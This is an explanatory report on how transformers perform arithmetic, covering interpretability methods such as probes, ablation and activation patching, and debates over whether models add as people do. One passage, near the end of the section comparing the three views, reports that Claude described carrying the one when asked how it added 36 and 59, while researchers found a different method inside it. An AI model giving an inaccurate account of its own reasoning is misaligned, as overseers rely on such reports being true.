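# Do transformers do arithmetic the way people do? What studies of arithmetic circuits show

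## What transformers are and what is being asked

A transformer is a type of neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Transformers underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given the text "36+59=", a modern transformer outputs 95, the same answer almost anyone who learned to add at school would give. But the same answer can come from different processes. One person might add the units and carry the one, another might add 36 and 60 and subtract one, a child might count up from one of the numbers, and someone who sees the sum often might remember it. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a transformer gets to 95 by a process like these or by one with no counterpart in human thought.

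The engineers who build these systems cannot answer the question from their designs. They choose how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network's internal workings relate to its behaviour. Arithmetic suits the field well because the right answer is never in doubt and researchers can generate thousands of test sums.

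### One sum, one forward pass

The text "36+59=" enters the network as tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Models split numbers into tokens differently. GPT-J, an open model with six billion adjustable settings, has a single token for each whole number up to 300, according to *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). Google's Gemma 2 2B splits every number into digits, according to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025). The sum is therefore four tokens long for GPT-J (36, +, 59, =) and six for Gemma. GPT-J can output 95 as a single token, whereas Gemma outputs the 9 first and, to get it right, has to account for the carry from 6+9 before it has written the units digit.

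Take the four-token version. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers that training has attached to that token. The vector is the starting content of the residual stream at that position. There is one residual stream per token, and every layer of the network reads from it and adds to it. Barez and colleagues write the work of one layer as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

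Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream from the previous layer, $\text{Attn}$ is what the attention heads add, $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream after that addition, and $\text{MLP}$ is what the MLP layer adds. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because the stream is a running total, researchers can separate its final state into the contributions of individual components, a method that much of this report relies on.

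Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At the current token, a head computes a vector called a query, and at that token and each earlier one it computes a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies into the current token's stream. A head cannot copy from a later token to an earlier one, so the stream at "36" never receives anything about 59, and no component can start to combine the two numbers before the position of 59.

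MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer expands the stream's vector into a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and projects the result back down to the original size. The original transformer used a function that sets negative values to zero. Without a nonlinear function, the layer could only form weighted sums. The function lets a neuron respond to a conjunction, such as one operand (one of the numbers being added) ending in 6 while the other ends in 9.

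After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the computation has worked, 95 has the highest probability. The whole computation from input to next token is called a forward pass, and it contains no written intermediate steps. A model that writes out its working runs one forward pass for each token it writes, with the text so far as the new input. The nearest human counterpart to a single pass is mental arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes computation within the pass as reasoning "in its head", and the quotation marks are the paper's own.

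Stolfo and colleagues found that when GPT-J adds numbers, attention in roughly layers 11 to 18 carries the operands to the last token, and MLP layers around layer 20 then produce the result there. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) reports that the attention heads that matter most attend almost entirely to the operands and the operator.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

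Researchers cannot read such a route off the raw numbers, partly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. They look instead for features, which are directions or units in the network's activity that represent an identifiable property, such as "ends in 5". A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. The field has three main tools for finding features and circuits, and some give stronger evidence than others.

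A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity out of the network's activity. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit sums, chosen so that the model got about half of them wrong. They recorded the residual stream at the equals sign and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct answer. In the deeper layers, the probes were still right more than 90 percent of the time. The operands were already readable at layer 5 but the correct total only much later, which suggests that the probes had not learned to do the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the stream holds partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model may fail to turn into output.

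A probe can read a quantity inside a network even when that quantity doesn't determine the network's output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the method and asked whether the model uses the information that the probe discovers. Often it need not. In experiments with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encode properties they don't rely on for their task. Outside arithmetic, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that reads truth and falsehood in the larger Gemma-2-9B and sorted the features behind it by whether the model's output was also sensitive to them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output changed between 13 and 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random features.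 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses.

Researchers test those hypotheses by interfering with the network. The blunter method is ablation, in which they switch off a component, by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see what the network can no longer do. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) used a refined version, mostly on Meta's Llama-3-8B. In the early layers, the researchers replaced the activity at each token with its average over many other sums containing the same token in the same place. The stream at "59" could then still reflect that this was a 59 in an addition problem, but not the particular numbers around it. The model could still add three numbers with this replacement in nearly half of its layers, but failed abruptly when it was extended further.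 The researchers then cut attention links until only the last token could read from the others, and only during two middle layers. The remaining network still got 99.5 percent of the three-number sums that the intact model had got right.

A person adding three numbers would normally add the first two and keep the subtotal. The cut network cannot form a subtotal at the second number, because no information about the first reaches that position, though it might still form one at the last token. It nevertheless adds three numbers as well as the intact model does. On sums of two numbers, the cut network kept only 85 percent of the intact model's correct answers, so the intact model must need the removed connections for some of those sums.

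Ablation can show that a component matters, but not what information it holds. If switching off a component ruins the answer to 36+59, the component may have held the number 36 or the fact that the text is a sum. Activation patching separates the two. Researchers run the network on one input and store its activity, then run it on a second input that differs in one respect and overwrite one component's activity with the stored version. If they copy a component's activity from 14+59 into a run on 36+59, any shift in the output from 95 towards 73 must come from the changed operand, since both inputs are sums.

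Stolfo and colleagues applied this to GPT-J, with questions in words such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They gave every component a score, which they call its indirect effect. For the example above, the score works out as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{73}}{p_{73}} + \frac{p_{95}}{q_{95}}\right) - 1$$

Here $p_{73}$ and $p_{95}$ are the model's probabilities for the two answers before patching, and $q_{73}$ and $q_{95}$ are its probabilities afterwards. If patching changes nothing, the score is zero. A large value means the copied activity strongly shifted the output from one answer to the other.

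A high score does not show whether a component carries the operands or the result. To find out, the team repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that have different operands but the same total, such as 25+7 and 14+18. The MLP layers around layer 20 lost most of their effect, as expected if they add the total to the stream, while the attention layers kept theirs, which fits with them transporting the operands. The evidence for this division of labour in GPT-J depends on this control.

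Only ablation and patching give causal evidence, because researchers change something inside the network and observe the effect, whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged. The results still need careful interpretation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying activity from a run that works into one that doesn't shows which activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which activity is necessary to keep it. The two tests can pick out different components. Some networks also contain backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, which makes the disabled heads look less important than they are. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, although the remaining 30 percent is usually still large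 enough to notice.

### Addition on a clock

Many circuit studies concern modular addition, which is easier to analyse than ordinary addition. In modular addition, results wrap round at a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock (9 + 5 = 14, and 14 − 12 = 2). Researchers have trained small transformers using a modulus of 113, with which 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13.

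Modular addition is closely related to ordinary addition. Addition with modulus 10 gives the last digit of a sum, so 6+9 gives 5, and addition with modulus 2 determines whether the sum is odd or even. A system that can do modular addition for a few well-chosen moduli can do much of what 36+59 requires, but it must also determine the size of the total, since 95 and 195 end in the same digit.

### A question about process

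This report asks how transformers do arithmetic, not how good AI systems are at mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. We can't tell from such a result how a model does arithmetic, just as we can't tell from a chess program's wins how it chooses its moves.

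Knowing that GPT-J's addition takes place in a handful of MLP layers at the last token doesn't help much either, because it only tells us where the addition happens. The layers might look the answer up or combine several partial results. Lindsey and colleagues found the latter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. To compare a model with a person, we need to know in what form each holds the numbers and what steps each takes from the operands to the total. We also need to decide how much detail a description must include before two processes count as different, and the parties disagree about that.

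The question of whether transformers do arithmetic the way people do is often confused with whether they understand numbers. Sceptics suspect that language models only match statistical patterns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this picture to a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which passes for intelligent by storing a giant table of replies. They argue that a network shows one kind of understanding when it stops relying on memorised cases and implements a compact procedure that covers them all. Their chief example is a small transformer that learned modular addition through a procedure that amounts to rotating points on a circle, which is not how schools teach it. They therefore credit models with some understanding while also calling them profoundly alien. Conversely, a child can carry the one correctly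 without knowing why it moves to the next column. Showing whether a model adds as people do therefore does not settle whether it understands addition.

The other question is whether models are conscious, which is even less closely connected to how they do arithmetic. A pocket calculator carries from column to column in binary, much as the school method does in tens, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign that it is conscious. Most adults can answer 3+4 without noticing any steps. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on how a whole system is organised would need to know much more about a model than how it adds.

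## Three answers to the question

People who accept the same circuit studies draw different conclusions from them. Some say transformers add in a way fundamentally unlike ours. Others say the resemblance is real. A third group says the question has no answer until we decide how much detail to use in describing a computation. No author sets out any of the three cases in full, and some offer arguments for more than one.

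### The difference is fundamental

Writers who call AI systems alien mean several different things. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish systems with unfamiliar capabilities, systems with unfamiliar goals and systems that produce ideas humans were unlikely to reach. They add a stronger possibility, that a model uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. The case from arithmetic doesn't need anything so strong. A number stored as a point on a circle is easy to describe in human terms, and the claim is only that people don't add that way. The case runs as follows:

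1. Models represent numbers in forms that people do not use when they add.
2. No single procedure leads from the operands to the total. Many partial mechanisms each narrow down the answer.
3. These mechanisms run in parallel, vary in quality and have no central control, whereas people can set a shortcut aside and apply one rule.
4. Models make errors that people who can add do not make.
5. Two systems that differ in their representations, procedures and errors do not do arithmetic in the same way.

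*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models represent numbers partly as quantities and partly as strings of characters. As a string, 199 is closer to 109 than to 200, because fewer characters have to change. But the measure of numerical distance comes from psychology, so the finding also gives some support to those who see a resemblance between models and people.

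The usual evidence for the lack of a single procedure is how Claude adds 36 and 59. Fast Company Middle East quotes Josh Batson, a researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, as saying that the model "learned a different strategy" from the one schools teach. He is comparing Claude's strategy with the written method, which many adults don't use in their heads.

Beckmann and Queloz make the fullest argument about parallel mechanisms. In their account, a model develops many mechanisms for one task during training because it has an immense capacity to memorise, and neither its architecture nor its training objective does much to limit their number. These mechanisms work at the same time, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing. In ordinary addition, they include checks on whether the total is even, as well as the rough estimates and last-digit calculations that Claude combines. The model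 outputs the number with the most combined support from these mechanisms.

Beckmann and Queloz find the same pattern outside arithmetic. A small transformer trained on the board game Othello combines rules about particular squares with "clock neurons" that favour edge squares late in the game. When Claude names Michael Jordan's sport, one pathway promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball.

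Beckmann and Queloz call a model a "motley mix" because its mechanisms range from verbatim memory through shallow shortcuts to general procedures. They compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who sorted a model's weights (the settings that training adjusts) by how much small changes to them raise the model's average error across many inputs. Removing the weights with little average effect suppressed recitation of memorised text but largely spared logical reasoning.

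When several mechanisms contribute to a model's answer, the others can override the most accurate one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of syllogisms, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the premises can override it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises.

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise the objection that people also rely on shortcuts and on competing parallel processes. They reply that people can override a heuristic and look for fewer principles that cover more cases. Models don't look for such principles in this way, so we can't tell from even a long run of correct answers whether a compact procedure or many shortcuts produced them.

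This reply falls short for arithmetic because it concerns what people can do when they reflect, and someone who answers 36+59 in two seconds may not be reflecting. The syllogism example doesn't cleanly separate models from people either, since psychologists have long documented that plausible content also sways human reasoners. A transformer also doesn't inevitably end up with a sprawling mix of methods. The small network that learned modular addition dropped its memorised answers because its training penalised large weights.

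The argument from errors appears in *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths*, a short thread on LessWrong, an online forum where many people interested in AI safety write. Shoggoths are H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, a popular image for something inhuman behind a chatbot's human manner. The original poster asked for evidence that a model's internal reasoning is very different from ours even though its output is human-like.

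One commenter suggested looking at mistakes. A model that worked like a human thinking about the question would probably add more reliably. Its mistakes also didn't look typical of a person at any stage of development, since someone who can add three-digit numbers can usually add five-digit ones. Someone replied that much of the trouble came from tokenization. A model that receives numbers in chunks has to memorise which digits each chunk contains, and researchers had helped small transformers by giving them one digit per token and reversing the order of the digits.

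In reply, one participant accepted that tokenization contributes but insisted that "the way it adds numbers is very inhuman", even where the output looks human on common, easy sums. The person defending the tokenization explanation then agreed that it gives no reason to believe the model uses a human-like algorithm, and said they had only been arguing about reliability. Nobody in the exchange produced a study of error patterns, and the commenter who proposed the test could only vaguely recall one. Another participant thought we understand too little about the algorithms of either models or humans to make such arguments.

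*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) later supplied some of the missing evidence. It reports that models that write a total from left to right look only one digit ahead for a carry, so they can get 147+255 wrong because the carry into the hundreds starts two digits away, in the units. People who add from right to left on paper don't have this problem.

Such errors may not reveal a different way of adding. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the underlying ability. A student who can't solve a problem mentally may solve it with pen and paper. By the same reasoning, a model that must commit to the hundreds digit first should be compared with a person who must also state that digit first.

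Those who see a real resemblance between how transformers and people do arithmetic mainly reject the third premise, which contrasts disorderly models with people who follow one rule. Those who want the level of description specified reject the fifth premise, because it leaves open how large a difference must be to count.

### The resemblance is real

The opposing case begins with people:

1. In mental arithmetic, people often combine remembered facts with estimates and shortcuts and do not run the school method from start to finish.
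2. Models learn about numbers from text that people wrote, mostly in base ten.
3. Learners under similar pressures tend to arrive at similar solutions.
4. Models show some of the same signs of how they handle numbers as people do.

If the first premise is right, combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit looks less foreign to human arithmetic. Even Beckmann and Queloz note in a footnote that the parts of Claude's circuit that track the final digits resemble human carrying, which in effect works in steps of 10, 100 and 1000.

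Several research groups have looked directly for human patterns in how models represent numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models space larger numbers more closely together, much like the compressed "mental number line" that psychologists attribute to people. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites an earlier study by Shah and colleagues that found further parallels with people in how the distance between two numbers, their size and their ratio affect models' representations of them.

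*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the length of reasoning models' written working with people's response times. When the sums were in numerals, a carry slowed people down and also made GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write more. But a model could match people in its written working and still calculate quite differently within a forward pass.

The premise about similar pressures also has defenders outside arithmetic. The linguist Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written, and asked why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that the aliens' brains may be similar enough to ours for us to learn something from them. It points to parallels between neural networks and the visual system, and between the structures linguists propose and those that emerge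 in language models.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of convergence for numbers in *Convergent Evolution*. They found that very different kinds of language model develop number representations that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps, and compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

The critics reject this premise about pressures more than any other. Beckmann and Queloz hold that the constraints and incentives that shape models differ starkly from those that shape human intelligence. Fu and colleagues compare models with each other, not with people. The same periodic pattern also appears in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so some of the convergence reflects the text alone.

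*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a related criticism of Centaur, a language model trained to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. A model's context window, the text it can draw on at once, in effect gives it unlimited working memory. People doing sums in their heads have far less working memory, and having to remember a carry might lead them to favour one method over another.

### The answer depends on the level of description

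The remaining view doesn't take a side on the circuits. It questions whether the other two are answering the same question.

1. We can describe one computation at several levels: what it computes, what representations and steps it uses, and what physical parts carry it out.
2. Two systems can match at one level and differ at another.
3. The words "the way people do" do not pick out a level.

Suppose a person and a model both get 95 by estimating that the total is in the nineties and working out that it ends in 5. At this level of detail, they use the same method. But if the model finds the 5 by rotating a point on a circle, while the person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, their methods differ at a finer level of detail.

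In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people and models resemble each other at two levels. At the level of thoughts, both do ordinary mathematics. Below that, both run on bizarre low-level algorithms, because in his view the brain also learns largely by predicting what comes next. His examples are the helices that Claude uses to decide where a line of text should break and the doughnut-shaped patterns of activity in brain cells that track location. These examples make it less surprising that a network would store a quantity on a curve, but they don't show that the brain adds with such curves. Alexander also grants that some algorithmic differences may be important.

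Millière and Rathkopf are more exact about which level matters. If the definition of an ability includes the physical material that carries it out, then by definition no silicon computer could share a human ability, whatever the evidence showed. They therefore ask about the algorithm instead. Researchers must still decide how abstractly to describe a mechanism and where its boundaries lie. The right choice depends on what they want to explain, and they may revise it in light of what they find.

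Millière and Rathkopf also use addition to illustrate what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it solves a problem differently from people. They count a general algorithm for addition as competence, even one people don't use, but not a table of memorised sums. Beckmann and Queloz take a similar view of understanding. Millière and Rathkopf's point is about whether a model can add, not whether it adds the way people do.

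Critics can reply that "the way people do" is less vague than this view assumes. Someone who asks how a child adds usually wants to know the steps, not the neurons, and cognitive science, following the neuroscientist David Marr, has long treated steps and representations as a separate level of analysis. This reply rules out both a description so coarse that every correct calculator adds as people do and one so fine that no two people add alike. It still leaves room to disagree about which differences in steps are large enough to matter.

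### Where the three views part

On **representation**, the same model can contain both the circles and the compressed number line. The answer depends on which of them the model uses when it adds, and on whether people have any counterpart to the circles. They might, since most people can tell at a glance whether a number is even and what digit it ends in.

The dispute over **procedure** is about whether people and models combine recall, estimation and shortcuts in the same way. A person may try one method and then another, whereas a model's mechanisms all contribute to one forward pass. Finding many rules of thumb in a model also doesn't rule out an exact method alongside them, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges.

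Errors could be evidence for either side. If models and people made the same mistakes on the same sums under comparable conditions, it would be hard to argue that they do arithmetic in fundamentally different ways. Different mistakes would be evidence against a resemblance only if tokenization and the order in which digits are written could not explain them.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but they had found a different method inside the model. Those who see a fundamental difference between models and people count this as further evidence. Alexander would answer that people can't report what their neurons do either. But a person who says "I carried the one" is describing steps, so the useful comparison is with how accurately people report their steps.

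Finally, circuit evidence is limited. Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The evidence about people is weaker still, because researchers can't copy activity from one sum into another as they can inside a model. They have to infer the steps largely from response times, errors and what people say they did.

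## When two ways of adding count as the same

David Marr explained his levels of analysis using a machine that adds, the supermarket cash register. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), sets out what we would need to know to understand one.

### The cash register

At the computational level, we describe what the cash register does and why. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether we pay for them in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. According to Marr, these conditions are enough to define addition, and they hold however the machine represents numbers.

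A description at the algorithmic level specifies how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary (32+4+1) and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each system makes some information explicit and the rest harder to recover. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two. The representation also affects which procedures are practical. Adding is easy in Arabic or binary numerals and awkward in Roman ones. Similarly, representing a number as a point on a circle with a period of ten makes its last digit explicit but hides its size.

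The implementation level concerns the physical parts. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register, with brain cells in place of transistors. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different materials can carry out the same process.

Marr's division into three levels is partly a matter of choice. Six years earlier, he had listed four, with mechanisms and hardware as separate levels, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976). McClamrock calls the three-way division promising but misleading in *Marr's Three Levels* (1991). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about consciousness in AI, splits the implementation level into three.

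Researchers who apply the levels to neural networks also disagree about which evidence bears on which level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places circuits and activation patching at the implementation level and uses errors and similarity judgements as evidence about algorithms. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) treats similarity between internal representations as evidence about the algorithmic level. If Ku and colleagues are right, an unfamiliar circuit isn't enough to show an unfamiliar algorithm. For example, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks whose circuits look different share a more abstract solution.

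### Four ways to get 75

Suppose four people add 27 and 48 in their heads.

1. By columns: 7 and 8 make 15, so the last digit is 5 and 1 carries over. Then 2, 4 and the carried 1 make 7.
2. By compensation: 48 is nearly 50, and 27+50 is 77. Taking away the extra 2 leaves 75.
3. By table and estimate: a memorised table of single-digit sums gives 5 as the last digit of 7+8. The total is roughly 25+50, so it is somewhere in the seventies.
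4. By remainders: an odd number plus an even number is odd. Dividing by 5 leaves 2 from 27 and 3 from 48, which together make another 5, so the total is a multiple of 5. An odd multiple of 5 in the seventies must be 75.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn would call these methods weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. (The last two do so only if the estimate is good enough. Rounding to 30+50 gives 80, which is equally close to 75 and 85.) Strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm, with the same representations and steps.

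Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a precise definition. Two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if every intermediate state $S$ of one has exactly one counterpart $f(S)$ in the other, and whenever the first goes from $S_1$ to $S_2$, the second goes from $f(S_1)$ to $f(S_2)$. He illustrates the difference with a computer that turns any number $n$ into

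$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n$$

A rival program ends by adding $2n-n$ instead of $n$. No test of the outputs could distinguish the two programs, and the philosopher Owen Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the two explanations can't both be true of the states the computer passes through.

Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* of his book *Computation and Cognition*, discusses several sources of evidence about which states those are, including errors. He cites BUGGY, a model of children's subtraction that uses many detailed rules to explain what look like random silly mistakes. Marr likewise observes that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways.

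The four methods for 27+48 would also produce different errors. Someone who forgets the carry gets 65, and someone who compensates in the wrong direction gets 79. A bad estimate can give 65 or 85, both with the right last digit, and a mistake about whether the total is odd or even gives 70. A single answer of 65 doesn't show whether someone used the column method or the table and estimate. A long run of answers might, because a bad estimate can make a total too large but forgetting a carry never does.

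Errors can also reflect something other than the steps a system uses to reach an answer. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. The model was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. This pattern fits a system that learned to predict likely text, and many counting procedures could produce it.

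Pylyshyn also looks for direct signs of intermediate states, such as what people say while they work or where their eyes move. Someone who mutters "seventy-seven" before answering 75 is probably compensating. But people also rationalise afterwards and leave steps out, so they may have taken a step they don't mention. In a model, researchers can search the residual stream for a representation of 77 and then use activation patching to test whether it affects the answer.

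For people, much of the evidence comes from timing, mainly from how response times vary between problems. The column method should take longer when there is a carry, while compensation should be quick whenever one number is close to a multiple of ten, with or without a carry.

Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people between one and six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later, he showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been in the list. A person could search the remembered list and stop at the match, or check every item, and would give the same answer either way. People took longer to respond when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. They apparently checked the whole list, even after finding a match.

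A forward pass doesn't provide this kind of timing evidence, because a transformer runs through the same layers for 27+48 as for 21+48. Pylyshyn's criterion for comparing algorithms by timing lets us treat a series of steps as one operation if the number of steps doesn't depend on the input. By that standard, an entire forward pass could count as a single operation, whether it looks up the answer or calculates it. Pylyshyn says that meeting the criterion is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. Comparisons between a person and a forward pass therefore have to rely on errors and intermediate states.

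Buller doubts that timing can show whether two processes use the same steps, even in people. Different kinds of brain event might carry out the same mental step in different amounts of time, so a difference in time need not mean a difference in steps. Pylyshyn accepts that equal times are not guaranteed, but thinks elementary steps may take roughly constant time in practice, and that agreement with other methods can support this assumption. Timing experiments on people only require this regularity to hold in human brains. A machine could still carry out the same steps in another material and at another speed.

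### The problem of grain

Which of the four methods count as the same depends on what the description records.

| What the description records | Which methods count as the same |
|---|---|
| The total | All four |
| Whether the method finds the last digit separately | Columns, table and estimate, and remainders; compensation is on its own |
| Whether it looks up 7+8 | Columns with table and estimate; compensation with remainders |
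| Whether it relies on an estimate | Table and estimate with remainders; columns with compensation |
| Every intermediate result | None |

The column method is grouped with table and estimate under one criterion and with compensation under another. Neither criterion is simply more detailed than the other, so the descriptions don't all fall on a single scale from coarse to fine.

A similar choice underlies the argument that models differ from people because their mechanisms run in parallel. A person using the column method can't finish the tens before working out the carry from the ones, whereas a system could find the last digit and estimate the sum at the same time. Marr called the distinction between serial and parallel processing "not fundamental at all", since a programmer can rewrite any parallel program to run serially. But he was answering people who thought the brain was too unlike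 a computer for a computer to do the same tasks, and he still placed the distinction at the level of algorithm, which is the level in dispute here.

Even people who share a method add differently if we describe what they do in enough detail. When adding in columns, one person may remember that 7 and 8 make 15, while another works it out as 7+7+1.

Pylyshyn chooses a level of detail by describing a process in terms of the system's basic operations, those that involve no further thinking. He draws on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of the study of problem solving, who warned that if the steps are too large, the important processing may happen inside one of them, and if they are too small, each choice looks arbitrary because the plan behind it is no longer visible.

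He adds that a basic operation, unlike reasoning, must not change with a person's beliefs and goals. For example, someone can choose to round 48 to 50 because it looks easier, but can't choose to have 7 + 8 bring 13 to mind.

Pylyshyn admits that no method guarantees finding the right level, and that practice can turn a slow sequence into a single operation. The right level may therefore be different for the same person as a child and as an adult. Comparing people with transformers is harder still, because if a transformer's basic operations are carried out by attention heads and neurons and a person's are acts of memory, the two differ before anyone has examined how either adds.

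Computer scientists run into the same problem with ordinary programs. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition captures what we mean by "the same algorithm". Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version repeatedly takes remainders. For 48 and 27 it produces 21, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3. The other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger and needs six subtractions to reach 3.

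Mathematicians use the name "Euclid's algorithm" for two versions, one that uses division and one that uses repeated subtraction. The versions have different steps and speeds, and a child who can subtract but not divide can use only the second. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose. A programmer short of memory may need to distinguish between two programs that a mathematician interested in the underlying idea would treat as the same.

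They also show that small differences can accumulate. One way to sort exam papers is to sort small piles by hand and then merge them. Slightly changing the size of the piles hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough such changes turn one standard sorting method into another. The same can happen with addition. Someone who adds in columns could memorise two-digit sums one at a time until they recall every answer, and no single sum would mark the change from calculating to recalling.

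One reply is to define sameness for a restricted kind of program. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) does this for functional programs. It counts two of them as expressing the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces, or records of their steps. But somebody still has to decide what goes into the record. Another option is to measure the distance between programs. Blass and colleagues knew of no natural measure, but a later paper with the same title as theirs, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), uses one. Distances suit the exam papers well, because many small distances can add up to a large one.

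Some cases are clear even when the boundary between categories is blurred. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are plainly bald. Similarly, remembering that 48 + 27 is 75 is plainly different from counting up from 48 to 75, at least for anyone who wants to know how a person adds.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, reach a similar view about the level of detail used to describe neural networks. A description that includes everything in a circuit fits only that circuit, while one that includes only inputs and outputs fits every circuit with the right outputs. They therefore compare networks only at a chosen level of abstraction.

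Their test does not require knowing what the algorithm is. They make altered copies of a network that keep its algorithm, then compare internal activity. Two networks count as equivalent if the first resembles the second at least as much as it resembles its own copies. They tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sorted the list first, and two relied on counting. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

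### Comparing models with the range among people

Nobody can make altered copies of a person, but Feather and colleagues use the natural differences between people to judge models of the brain. A model passes their test if it differs from individual brains no more than those brains differ from each other. We can apply the same idea to arithmetic and say that a model adds in a "fundamentally different" way if it differs from people more than they differ from each other.

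Let $X_i$ be a record of how person $i$ does a large set of sums, including errors and any evidence of intermediate steps, and let $X_m$ be the matching record for a model. Given a measure of distance $\mathcal{M}$, researchers would compare two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{people}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\} \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The difference is fundamental if the distances in the second set are systematically larger. Someone still has to choose $\mathcal{M}$, so the problem of grain remains, and Feather and colleagues accept that each measure produces a different test. But the same measure now applies to both comparisons, so a very fine description can no longer make a model look alien just because it differs from everyone in some detail. People differ from each other in such details too.

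A model may pass the test because the data are poor. Noisy records make people look more varied than they are, which helps a model pass, and a small study may miss a real difference. Feather and colleagues attribute these problems to the data, not the test, and say researchers can reduce them by collecting more. Their examples from neuroscience suggest that the test is neither trivial nor impossible to pass. For one visual area in macaques, models reach about 90 percent of the similarity found between animals, while for part of the frontal cortex they fall far short.

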